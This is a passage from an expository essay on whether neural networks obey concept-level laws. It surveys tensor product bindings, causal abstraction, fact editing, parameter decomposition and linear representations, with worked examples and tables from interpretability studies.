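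We can also recover the words of "house boat" from these numbers. Half the sum of the two numbers in each row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is house, the first word. Half the difference gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which is boat. This operation, called unbinding, is itself a weighted sum. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) notes that unbinding makes no errors whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a mixture of the others. In general, every unit helps to encode the filler of every role, so no unit or group of units is reserved for the first word.

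Unbinding is no longer exact when there are more roles than dimensions. Suppose we add a third role with the vector (1, 0), which is a mixture of the other two. Reading out the first word now returns that word plus half of the third word. Smolensky considered it an advantage that the representation degrades gradually as structures grow, whereas a fixed set of slots would run out.

The tensor product answers the objection that networks have no symbols with parts, but it is less clear whether it also makes them Classical. Suppose we want to turn "house boat" into "boat house". A symbolic program would read the two words and write them in the opposite order. In the example, changing the sign of the second column swaps the vectors for "first" and "second", so the network reverses the words in one step without extracting either of them. Smolensky proved in his 2012 paper on symbolic functions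 that each function in a certain class of recursive functions over trees of symbols can be computed by a single linear transformation. He concluded that such a function has a symbolic description, although no algorithm over symbols describes how the network gets from input to output.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that this still fits their definition. They require the structure of an expression to correspond to physical relations in the system, and those relations to cause its behaviour, but the parts don't have to sit in separate places. By that standard, the four units seem to implement a symbol structure, and changing the sign of a column is a process that responds to it. It is still disputed whether the steps in between also have an exact symbolic description, and the answer can vary from one network to another.

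### Bindings in trained networks

Smolensky designed tensor products by hand. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, asked whether networks learn something similar without being designed to. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update their activity after each. An encoder turned a list of up to six digits into a single vector, and a decoder produced an output list from that vector.

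The researchers then fitted a sum of filler–role bindings, followed by a linear transformation, to the encoder's vectors. They had to specify the roles in advance, but the fitting procedure found the vectors for the roles and digits. To test the fit, they gave the original decoder the fitted vectors in place of the encoder's, without retraining it, and measured the share of correct outputs, which they call the substitution accuracy. The table gives this accuracy for four tasks and four of the six role schemes they tried, averaged over five training runs.

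| Task | Position from the left | Position from the right | Both positions | No order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| copy the list | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| reverse the list | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| alternate digits from the two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| sort the digits | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The "both positions" scheme has an advantage because it has more roles to fit (21 for lists of up to six digits, compared with 6 for either single direction). But the number of roles can't explain the result for reversal, where counting from the right succeeds and counting from the left fails, because both schemes have the same number. A sum of bindings can also replace the encoder, even though the encoder applies nonlinear functions at every step and the sum contains none.

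However, none of the six schemes was a good fit for networks that read and wrote in both directions, although those networks were also worse at the task. A scheme that ignores word order did nearly as well as the others on most tests of four sentence models of the time. The sorting result suggests a reason, since sorting doesn't depend on the original order and the network seems to have discarded most of it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks learn structured representations only when the task requires them. This is awkward for Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted systematicity to follow from the architecture of the mind, because here training determines whether the same architecture acquires structure.

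In a follow-up, *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) had a second network learn the roles instead of choosing them by hand. They applied it to a model trained on SCAN, a task of translating short commands into sequences of actions. When they edited the model's internal vectors according to the structure they had found, the output changed as predicted.

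### Testing an algorithm by intervening

Editing a network's internal states is a better test of which algorithm it implements than comparing outputs. One program might add a, b and c by first computing a + b, and another by first computing b + c. They always give the same answer, so we can only tell them apart by changing an intermediate value.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to define precisely what it takes for a system to implement a computation. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes it from others. Intervening on a variable means overriding its function, for instance by holding the variable at a fixed value.

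The definition needs an alignment map τ, which translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second map ω, which translates interventions. Writing L for the network, H for the algorithm and i for an intervention on the network, the requirement is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

The relation between the levels is exact if, for every permitted intervention, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

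The following example adapts a small network of theirs, with the signs of two weights chosen so that the arithmetic works. Its input is four digits, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two digits are equal and whether the last two are equal, then reports whether these two answers agree.

The network's first layer has four units, which compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). Let p be the sum of the first two activities and q the sum of the last two. When every input is 0 or 1, p is 0 if x₁ and x₂ are equal and 1 if they differ, and q is 0 or 1 in the same way for x₃ and x₄. The next layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output unit adds the first two of these, subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two, and replaces a negative result with zero. An output of 0 means "agree" and anything above 0 means "disagree".

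The alignment map matches the algorithm's first check to the first two units and its second check to the other two. In both cases, the map translates equal activities as "equal". An interchange intervention tests this map by copying part of the network's state from one input to another:

1. Run the network on a base input, 1 0 0 0. The first layer's activities are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the output is 0.01, so the network reports "disagree".
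2. Run it on a source input, 1 1 0 1. The activities are 0, 0, 0, 1 and the output is again 0.01, or "disagree".
3. Run the base input again, but replace the first two activities with those from the source. All four activities are now 0, so the output is 0, which means "agree".
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. The answer to its first check comes from the source ("equal") and the answer to its second check from the base (also "equal"), so it predicts "agree".

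This test is demanding because neither input produces "agree" by itself. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Each of the two checks has 256 swaps, since any of the 16 possible inputs can be the base and any can be the source, and the network passes all 512.

The units here are quasi-linear, as in Smolensky's argument, yet the higher-level law is exact and does not resemble a weighted sum. It is exact partly because the map ignores differences that don't matter to the algorithm, such as the size of any output above 0. If we force the first two units to 1 and 1, a state no input can produce, the map translates this as "equal", but the network treats the pair as unequal. Geiger and colleagues restrict this kind of abstraction to states that can arise from actual inputs, so even an exact implementation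 holds only within a certain domain. The weights in this example were also chosen by hand rather than learned.

### When no unit matches a variable

In the last example, each variable of the algorithm had its own units. In trained networks, variables usually share units. Geiger and colleagues point out that one can divide the same system into variables in different ways, which lets us look for an algorithm even when its variables share units.

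Suppose a network adds a, b and c, and our hypothesis is that it computes S = a + b first. Its hidden layer has two units, and the invented weights produce the activities

h = S × (0.8, 0.6) + c × (−0.6, 0.8).

The output is 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which always equals S + c. For the base input 1, 2, 3, the hidden activities are 0.6 and 4.2 and the output is 6. For the source input 4, 5, 6, they are 3.6 and 10.2 and the output is 15. If the hypothesis is right, copying S from the source into the base should give 9 + 3 = 12. Copying only the first unit gives 6.6 and copying only the second gives 14.4, so a search through single units would reject the hypothesis.

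The directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are at right angles, so we can rotate the axes of the activity space to line up with them. In the new coordinates, the base state is (3, 3) and the source state is (9, 6). If we copy only the first coordinate from the source to the base and rotate back, the hidden activities are 5.4 and 7.8, and the output is 12, as predicted.

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns it. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions to give each variable. The method then performs many swaps in rotated coordinates and adjusts the rotation to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's predictions, while the network's weights stay fixed. Afterwards, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs of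 inputs not used in the search. Restricting the map to a rotation matters because allowing any function would make the test far too easy to pass.

Most trained networks will fail some of the swaps, so we also need a measure of error. Interchange intervention accuracy counts failures but ignores their size, so an output of 11.9 instead of 12 counts the same as an output of 40, unless one rounds the answers first. *Approximate Causal Abstractions* (Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern, 2019) instead measures the distance between two higher-level states: the translated result of intervening on the lower-level system, and the result the higher-level model gives. In the strictest version, the error is the largest such distance over all the permitted interventions and starting conditions. The two measures can disagree, since a model that is nearly always right but occasionally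 wrong by a large amount has both high accuracy and a large maximum error.

These measures provide a map, a set of conditions and an error, all of which Smolensky's phrase "there are senses in which" leaves unspecified. They also make the exact and approximate views easier to compare, because an exact implementation is the case with zero error.

### Symbol structures in language models

The strongest recent evidence for this view concerns language models, which nobody designed to contain symbols. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) first repeats the earlier kind of test on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When a fitted sum of bindings replaced the encoder's vector, the decoder still gave the correct output 99.97 per cent of the time on average. The fitted sum accounted for about 94 per cent of the variation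 in the encoder's activity. The remaining 6 per cent apparently made almost no difference to the output, so a description that only approximates a network's activity can still capture its behaviour almost exactly.

Zhang and McCoy then tested the equation on three language models with between 8 and 20 billion weights, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. The roles were subject, verb and object. The equation accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the models' activity at the full stop, where earlier work had found a summary of the sentence. For three models built to produce sentence representations, it accounted for over 90 per cent. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because nothing trains their activity at the full stop specifically to represent the sentence. That is plausible, but the symbolic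 description could still miss a lot of the language models' activity.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, went further in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) by changing what the models do. They found binding structure in seven language models and studied one of them, GPT-OSS-20b, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. In one intervention, they input "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and edited the internal representation to move "clever" from the subject to the object. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

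Another of their tests bears on systematicity. They fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" appears but is never the subject, and it then worked for sentences in which "scientist" is the subject. If the models stored "scientist as subject" as a feature with no parts, the first set of sentences would have contained no information about it. The models therefore apparently do not rely on the kind of feature that Fodor and Pylyshyn said could not explain systematic thought.

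Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly claim these results as support for symbols with parts, but the results give weaker support to the claim that a language model runs an exact algorithm over those symbols. The fitted equation replaces only the process that produces a representation, and the model's ordinary weights still carry out all the later computation. McCoy and colleagues describe the match as a close approximation and report that the model's behaviour is "largely unchanged" after the replacement.

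## The view that distributed knowledge rules out concept-level laws

Smolensky thought concept-level laws were approximate, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought they were exact, but both sides assumed that a network contains something for such laws to describe. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a 1988 commentary published with Smolensky's article, that this assumption is probably false if Smolensky is right about networks.

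### From inexact laws to no entities

Stich began from Smolensky's claim that exact laws exist only at the unit level. He argued that if this claim is right, concept-level theories are false, just as classical mechanics is false if quantum mechanics is true. But he knew that a false theory can be about real things. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus's theory gave no reason to doubt that the planets exist.

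Caloric is a different case. Physicists once explained heat as the flow of an elastic fluid called caloric, and their theory made increasingly accurate predictions. The kinetic theory then made better ones by treating heat as the motion of molecules. Nothing in the kinetic theory resembles a fluid, so physicists concluded that caloric doesn't exist.

Stich thought mental symbols were more like caloric, which scientists discarded, than like planets, which they kept when their theories changed. Suppose someone who believed that the hippie touched the debutante comes to believe that he did not. A symbolic model represents the change by adding a negation sign to a stored expression. Retraining a network to give the new answer shifts weights all over it, and generally no stable group of elements stands for the proposition both before and after. Stich admitted that philosophers had no agreed test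 for when a change of theory eliminates something, so one has to judge whether the old and new entities are "deeply and fundamentally different".

This argument depends mainly on whether any part or state of a network corresponds to a concept or a belief. It matters little that the laws are inexact, since the ideal gas law is also only approximately true and gases still have pressure.

### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

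Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, made the case in more detail. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires. According to Ramsey and his co-authors, it treats beliefs as separate states. Each has a content, a person can gain or lose one while keeping the rest, and a belief can be active on one occasion and idle on another.

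Their example is Inspector Clouseau, who hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. According to folk psychology, there is a fact about which of these beliefs he relied on.

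They then trained a network for which, they argued, there would be no such fact. Network A has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. The first eight inputs code an animal and the other eight code something it might have, so "dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The training set contained ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "fish have legs". Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two propositions outside the training set, "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false.

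Network A stores all this in 73 numbers: 64 weights into the hidden layer, 4 weights out of it, and 5 biases, which are constants that the hidden and output units add to their sums. Each answer depends on many of these numbers, each of which affects many answers. Ramsey and his co-authors concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition helped to produce a given answer. In a semantic network, an older kind of model, each proposition has its own node, so one can see whether a search reached that node and can delete it without disturbing the rest.

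To train Network B, they added a seventeenth proposition, "fish have eggs". They found many differences between its weights and Network A's, but none that they could identify as the extra belief. In their view, countless other networks could also store the information that dogs have fur, and these networks form a "chaotically disjunctive set" with nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe. This is their most direct argument against concept-level laws, because a law about everyone who believes that dogs have fur requires those believers to have something in common.

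The conclusion applies only if the right account of human memory is a network that spreads its knowledge widely, has hidden units with no clear meaning of their own, and serves as a psychological theory rather than as an account of how the brain runs a symbolic program. Ramsey and his co-authors took no position on whether such an account is right. They expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the argument as a reason to reject connectionism.

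The published input codes complicate the example. All three animal codes begin with 11, so the eight weights from the first two input units take part in every answer, as the argument requires. But "eggs" is the only property whose code begins with 11, while the codes for the other seven begin with 00. In Network B, the eight weights from the first two property units therefore affect the answer about fish and eggs and none of the other sixteen. Setting them to zero would remove something specific to one proposition, though it might not remove the belief, because the rest of the code for eggs overlaps with the code for fins and the network might still answer "true". The separation is an accident of the coding rather than something the network learned. Even so, one has to check whether a network's knowledge is inseparable, rather than infer it just from the fact that training adjusted many weights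 together.

### From weights to regions of activity

Paul Churchland, whose account of reduction appeared earlier, hoped that a theory of networks would replace folk psychology. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), he proposed that a creature's theory of the world is the setting of its weights. One can picture this setting as a point in a space with one dimension for each adjustable number (73 for Network A), and learning moves that point through the space.

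No two brains have the same weights, or even the same number of connections, so on this account no two people share a theory. A tiny change to one connection also counts as a change of theory, even if it never affects what the person thinks or does. To avoid these problems, Churchland turned to the activity space of the hidden units. One of his favourite examples was a network that distinguishes the sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks. After training, mines produce activity in one region of the space and rocks in another, with typical cases well inside their region. Two networks with different weights could divide the space in the same way.

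The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this only moves the problem. If two networks have different hidden units, the axes of their activity spaces mean different things, so it is unclear what would make a region in one space the same as a region in the other. Laakso and Cottrell answered in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), and again in a longer article in 2000, that one should compare distances within each network instead of positions across networks.

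| Input | Network with two hidden units | Network with three hidden units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dog | (0, 0.6) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| cat | (0.3, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| fish | (0.8, 0) | (0.5, 0, 1) |

No unit in one network behaves like any unit in the other. But in both networks, the distance from dog to cat is 0.5, from dog to fish 1.0, and from cat to fish about 1.12, so the two networks arrange the animals identically. To compare real networks, researchers list the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and measure how closely the two lists agree.

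Laakso and Cottrell trained networks on the same categorisation task with different input codes and different numbers of hidden units, and found that the hidden activities ended up similar in this sense. Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski (1990) had suggested something like it for brains in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, where they wrote that systems with different synapses may process information alike because their state spaces share properties.

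This weakens the claim that networks with the same knowledge have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe. The theory can describe distances between patterns of activity, and a concept-level law could refer to those distances. But networks can arrange inputs alike for different reasons. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that researchers who compare systems by their patterns of similarity can draw incorrect conclusions about mechanism. We also can't tell from similar distances whether one belief, rather than another, caused an answer.

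### Explaining a level without abolishing it

Optics fits Smolensky's view that a lower-level theory usually enriches the ones above it. Churchland and Sejnowski point out that when physicists reduced optics to the theory of electromagnetic radiation, light did not disappear, and studying it in its own terms remained respectable. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan argues that a failure to vindicate folk psychology wouldn't show it to be false, just as quantum physics doesn't show that there are no tables or chairs.

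These replies show that elimination doesn't follow just from having a better lower-level theory. But Stich could accept all of them and answer that light has a counterpart in electromagnetic theory, while beliefs have none in a network. Corbi instead questions how separate folk psychology takes beliefs to be. In his view, a belief's identity depends partly on the person's other beliefs, though beliefs are still discrete to some degree. A network could then match folk psychology without storing each belief separately.

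Another reply is that a belief is a pattern of activity in the network's hidden units rather than something stored in its weights. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on a particular set of activities, and a different proposition generally produces a different set. Garrison Cottrell, who later worked on the distance method, was among those who suggested this view. Ramsey and colleagues objected that these patterns don't last long enough to be beliefs. You have presumably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, but a network has only one pattern of activity at a time.

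The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested repairing this by treating the lasting belief as the network's disposition to produce the pattern, much as sugar is disposed to dissolve even when dry. Ramsey and his co-authors replied that the same weights underlie all these dispositions, so one still can't say that the belief about the hotel had an effect while the belief about the train did not.

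The activity reply seems right about thoughts that occur on a particular occasion. McCoy and colleagues showed with "clever" that editing one part of a sentence's representation changes how a language model behaves. One could try the same with Clouseau by changing the activity that represents the hotel but not the activity that represents the train. But this doesn't show how the model's weights store what it knows between occasions. Ramsey and his co-authors conceded that a hidden, separable encoding in the weights would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to find one.

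### Tracing and editing single facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to locate individual facts in language models. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the representation of "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and restored the original activity at one layer and one word position at a time. A place mattered for recalling the fact if restoring its activity brought back "Seattle". Among the feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately, restoring the middle layers at the last word of the subject had the strongest effect.

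They next changed facts by editing one weight matrix W in such a layer. Suppose the subject produces an activity pattern k, which the matrix turns into Wk, and the new fact requires the output v instead. The edited matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)aᵀ,

where a is a list of numbers chosen so that aᵀk = 1. Multiplying W′ by k then gives exactly v. Any other pattern x changes by (v − Wk) times aᵀx, so patterns for which aᵀx is zero are unaffected, and Meng and colleagues chose a to disturb typical patterns as little as possible. With an edit of this kind, they could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome while most of its other answers stayed the same.

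This looks like the case of Henry, another character in the 1990 paper, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only where the car keys are. But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that fact and layer. The tracing results were almost useless for predicting where editing would work, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. An edit can evidently override a fact without changing the place where the model stored it. Successful edits therefore show that one can add a fairly specific association to the weights, but they don't show whether the original knowledge was separable.

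### Splitting the weights into parts

Since 2025, researchers have tried to divide a network's existing weights into parts without starting from a particular fact. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. But a set of weights can be a sum of parts in endlessly many ways, just as 5 is both 2 + 3 and 1 + 4, so a useful division must meet some further requirement.

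Dan Braun and colleagues proposed three criteria for the parts in the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The parts must add up to the original weights, the network should use as few of them as possible for any one input, and each part should be simple. The method estimates how much each part contributes to an output and keeps only the top few. It worked on toy networks, but every part took up as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher had to guess in advance how many parts an input would need.

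Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the parts much smaller by writing each weight matrix as a sum of pieces of the form uvᵀ. Each piece measures how much of the direction v is present in the incoming activity and adds that amount of the direction u to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

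The method then works as follows:

1. For each input, a small auxiliary network gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1.
2. The method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, and a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount.
3. Training adjusts the pieces and the auxiliary network so that the model's output changes as little as possible, while a penalty pushes the importances towards 0.

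Shrinking the unneeded pieces in random combinations is a stricter test than deleting them all at once. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, even though both are active. Deleting only one changes the output by 3, so the method should count both as important. On toy networks with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms, including in two networks where the attribution-based method had failed.

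For each input, the importances show which parts of the stored knowledge the network used and which it did not. Ramsey and his co-authors called it senseless to ask this.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stronger version, called adversarial parameter decomposition, to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Besides shrinking the unneeded pieces at random, this method searches for the combinations that do the most damage and trains against them. It found about 10,000 pieces in use across 24 weight matrices, of which the model needed an average of 205, or about 2 per cent, at each position in a text. The pieces tended to be active for coherent categories of input.

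The table shows how idle the other 98 per cent are by giving the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The last column gives the share of its total training computation that the original model had used when it had the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
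| unneeded pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The loss rises by less than a tenth in the last row, but the model is then no better than it was an eighth of the way through training. The adversarial search does more harm. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the model's predictions diverge from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure, and by 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search wouldn't be desirable. Still, pieces labeled unneeded can matter in some combinations, so the separation is approximate. Some pieces also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

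It is also unclear how well the method extends to larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method, which ties each piece of a weight matrix to a feature of the network's activity and trains the pieces to reproduce that matrix's output rather than the whole model's. They tested one matrix from each of three models, the largest with 8 billion weights.

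In one test, a language model saw four texts on which a piece was active and one text from a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing gives a score of 0.2. In another, the researchers deleted the pieces that most affected a chosen feature, measured how concentrated the change was on that feature, and took the ratio of this to the result of deleting random pieces. A ratio of 1 means the change was no more concentrated than with random deletions.

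| Test and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| odd one out, Cao's method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| odd one out, adversarial method | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| deletion ratio, Cao's method | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| deletion ratio, adversarial method | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The inventors of one method ran this comparison, so the other method's poor scores may partly reflect how they set it up. They did try more favourable settings for it on the odd-one-out test, and got much the same result on the larger models. Their own method's edits also change features they are not meant to change. On Qwen-3-8B, the total change in the target feature was 0.053 times the change in the other features. There are many more of these other features, which lowers the ratio, but deleting one proposition without changing anything else would require much greater precision.

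Cao and colleagues also split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and studied how the pieces interact. Two pieces interact strongly if one writes along a direction that the other reads and both are active on the same text. For example, a piece active in contexts that mention NBC, ABC or Fox interacts strongly with a later piece active in news contexts generally. These interactions are close to the weighted connections between concepts that Smolensky described, but the researchers found them in the trained weights instead of deriving them from the form of the equations.

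However, the pieces don't correspond neatly to beliefs. In another part of GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found a piece for "word following a name" rather than the more specific "word after John" they might have hoped for. Such a piece helps process many sentences but isn't a belief in any of them. A network could therefore lack separate stored beliefs of the kind Ramsey and his co-authors described and still obey approximate laws about names, news organisations and other concepts.

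## How closely concept-level descriptions fit today's networks

Approximate laws about names or news organisations are only useful if we know how large their errors are, and the three views lead us to expect different errors. If Smolensky is right, the error should be small under conditions that we can state, and should grow outside them. If a network implements an exact algorithm, the error should disappear once we find the right algorithm, except for failures that we can blame on the medium. If eliminativists are right, concept-level descriptions should do badly almost everywhere, because they refer to things the network doesn't contain. (Stich and his co-authors argued about what exists rather than about the size of errors, so this last prediction is a translation of their view.)

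### Concepts as directions

Smolensky's argument from linear sums assumes that each concept has its own pattern of activity and that these patterns add together. Researchers now study a version of this assumption called the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions or linear subspaces (such as planes) in their activity space. If it is true, we can measure how strongly a concept is present with a weighted sum of unit activities, and strengthen the concept by adding its direction to the network's activity.

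There is good evidence that some concepts work this way, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) lists much of it. Early word vectors, built only from which words occur together, had directions for semantic concepts. In networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, researchers later found directions for the positions on an Othello board, for whether a statement is true, and for quantities such as latitude and year of birth.

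These findings support a weak form of the hypothesis, that networks encode some concepts linearly. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from a strong form, in which networks encode all concepts linearly. Finding more linearly encoded concepts cannot prove the strong form, which a single counterexample would refute.

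### Seven days in a circle

Engels and colleagues looked for concepts that need more than one direction. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into separate quantities, such as latitude and longitude, or into directions that are active only one at a time, such as a separate direction for each breed of dog.

They used sparse autoencoders to find such features. These are auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite each pattern of activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The researchers grouped similar directions in dictionaries for two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and looked at the activity each group accounted for. In both models, one group arranged the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months.

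They then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months. They moved the activity for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activity at that word to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activity. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 problems about days, so a model can represent a cycle without being able to calculate with it.

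A concept represented as a circle is a counterexample to the claim that every concept is a single direction, but is consistent with the broader claim that every concept lies in a linear subspace, because a circle lies in a plane. Engels and colleagues call their features linear in this broader sense.

The circle also suggests that the model treats a point between two days as a time between them. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more directly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and doubted it. Explicit clock times moved a day at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. When the researchers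 pushed a day halfway towards its neighbour and asked the model when a train leaves, the predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

They also moved the activity around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured the effect near the end of the network. The effect changed little near each day and a lot between one day and the next. A concept-level variable with seven separate values therefore seems to fit better than a continuous one.

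If later layers do flatten small deviations around each day, a law about days could be more accurate than the activities underneath it. Errors would then shrink from layer to layer, whereas in the tanh example they grew from step to step. Digital chips work this way, treating any voltage within a certain range as a 1. This gives some limited support to the implementation view. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know what causes these flat regions, and that the model's outputs for the names of the days account for a substantial part of the staircase. Days of the week are also already discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour could behave differently.

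Their last experiment tests how closely patterns combine by addition. They took short excerpts of web text that end in a day of the week and located each one in the plane of the circle. Excerpts ending in the same day were widely scattered, typically 0.65 times the circle's radius from their average position. They then replaced the final day of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average position of the seven versions, which removes whatever the context contributes equally to all days. The scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius. Measured by squared distance, adding "context" and "day" accounts for about seven eighths of the variation, which is close to what Smolensky assumed.

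### A code with no directions

Csordás and colleagues found a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis. They trained gated recurrent networks, whose learned gates control how much of each new input enters the network's state, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. After reading a sequence, the network must hold all of it in one pattern of activity, and the obvious guess is that each position in the sequence has its own subspace.

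The smallest networks instead store each symbol at a different scale, which the researchers compare to the layers of an onion. In a simplified example, a single unit stores the digits 3, 5 and 2 as the activity 0.352. The digits all lie along the same direction, so no weighted sum can pick out the 5. Reading the 5 requires first working out the 3 and subtracting it. In terms of Smolensky's tensor products, the roles in this example are the numbers 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, which are multiples of one another, so linear unbinding is impossible.

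The researchers tested three descriptions by editing the stored sequence and checking whether the network produced the sequence each description predicts. For the onion code, the edit subtracts the old symbol's vector and adds the new symbol's, both scaled for the position. The table shows how accurate these edits were for networks of different sizes, averaged over five training runs.

| Description | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
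| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a subspace for each symbol | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| a subspace for each pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| onion code | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The two smallest networks repeat 95 and 97 per cent of sequences correctly, although neither linear description works for them. They still have concept-level variables, because someone who knows the code can change the symbol at a given position with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Someone who looked only for subspaces would miss these variables, so the failure of a linear map isn't evidence for eliminativism until we have tried other maps.

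Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks tend to use separate subspaces when they have enough capacity for the task. The implications for large language models are unclear, because they have far more units but also far more to represent.

### A linear map for each relation

Even if concepts are directions, the computation between them could be highly nonlinear. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to approximate one part of this computation, the step from a subject such as Miles Davis to a fact about him, such as the instrument he plays. Let s be the activity for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and o the activity at the last layer, from which the model reads off "trumpet". The layers in between apply many nonlinear functions. The method goes as follows:

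1. For one example, measure how much each number in o changes when one slightly changes each number in s. The resulting table of slopes is called the Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians of eight examples of the same relation, which gives a matrix W, and calculate a constant b in a similar way.
3. For a new subject, predict o with the formula βWs + b.

This is like replacing tanh with a straight line of the same slope. The factor β is greater than 1 because the averaged slopes underestimate how much o changes. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this underestimate to layer normalisation, which rescales activity and so discards its overall size. They chose one value of β for each language model.

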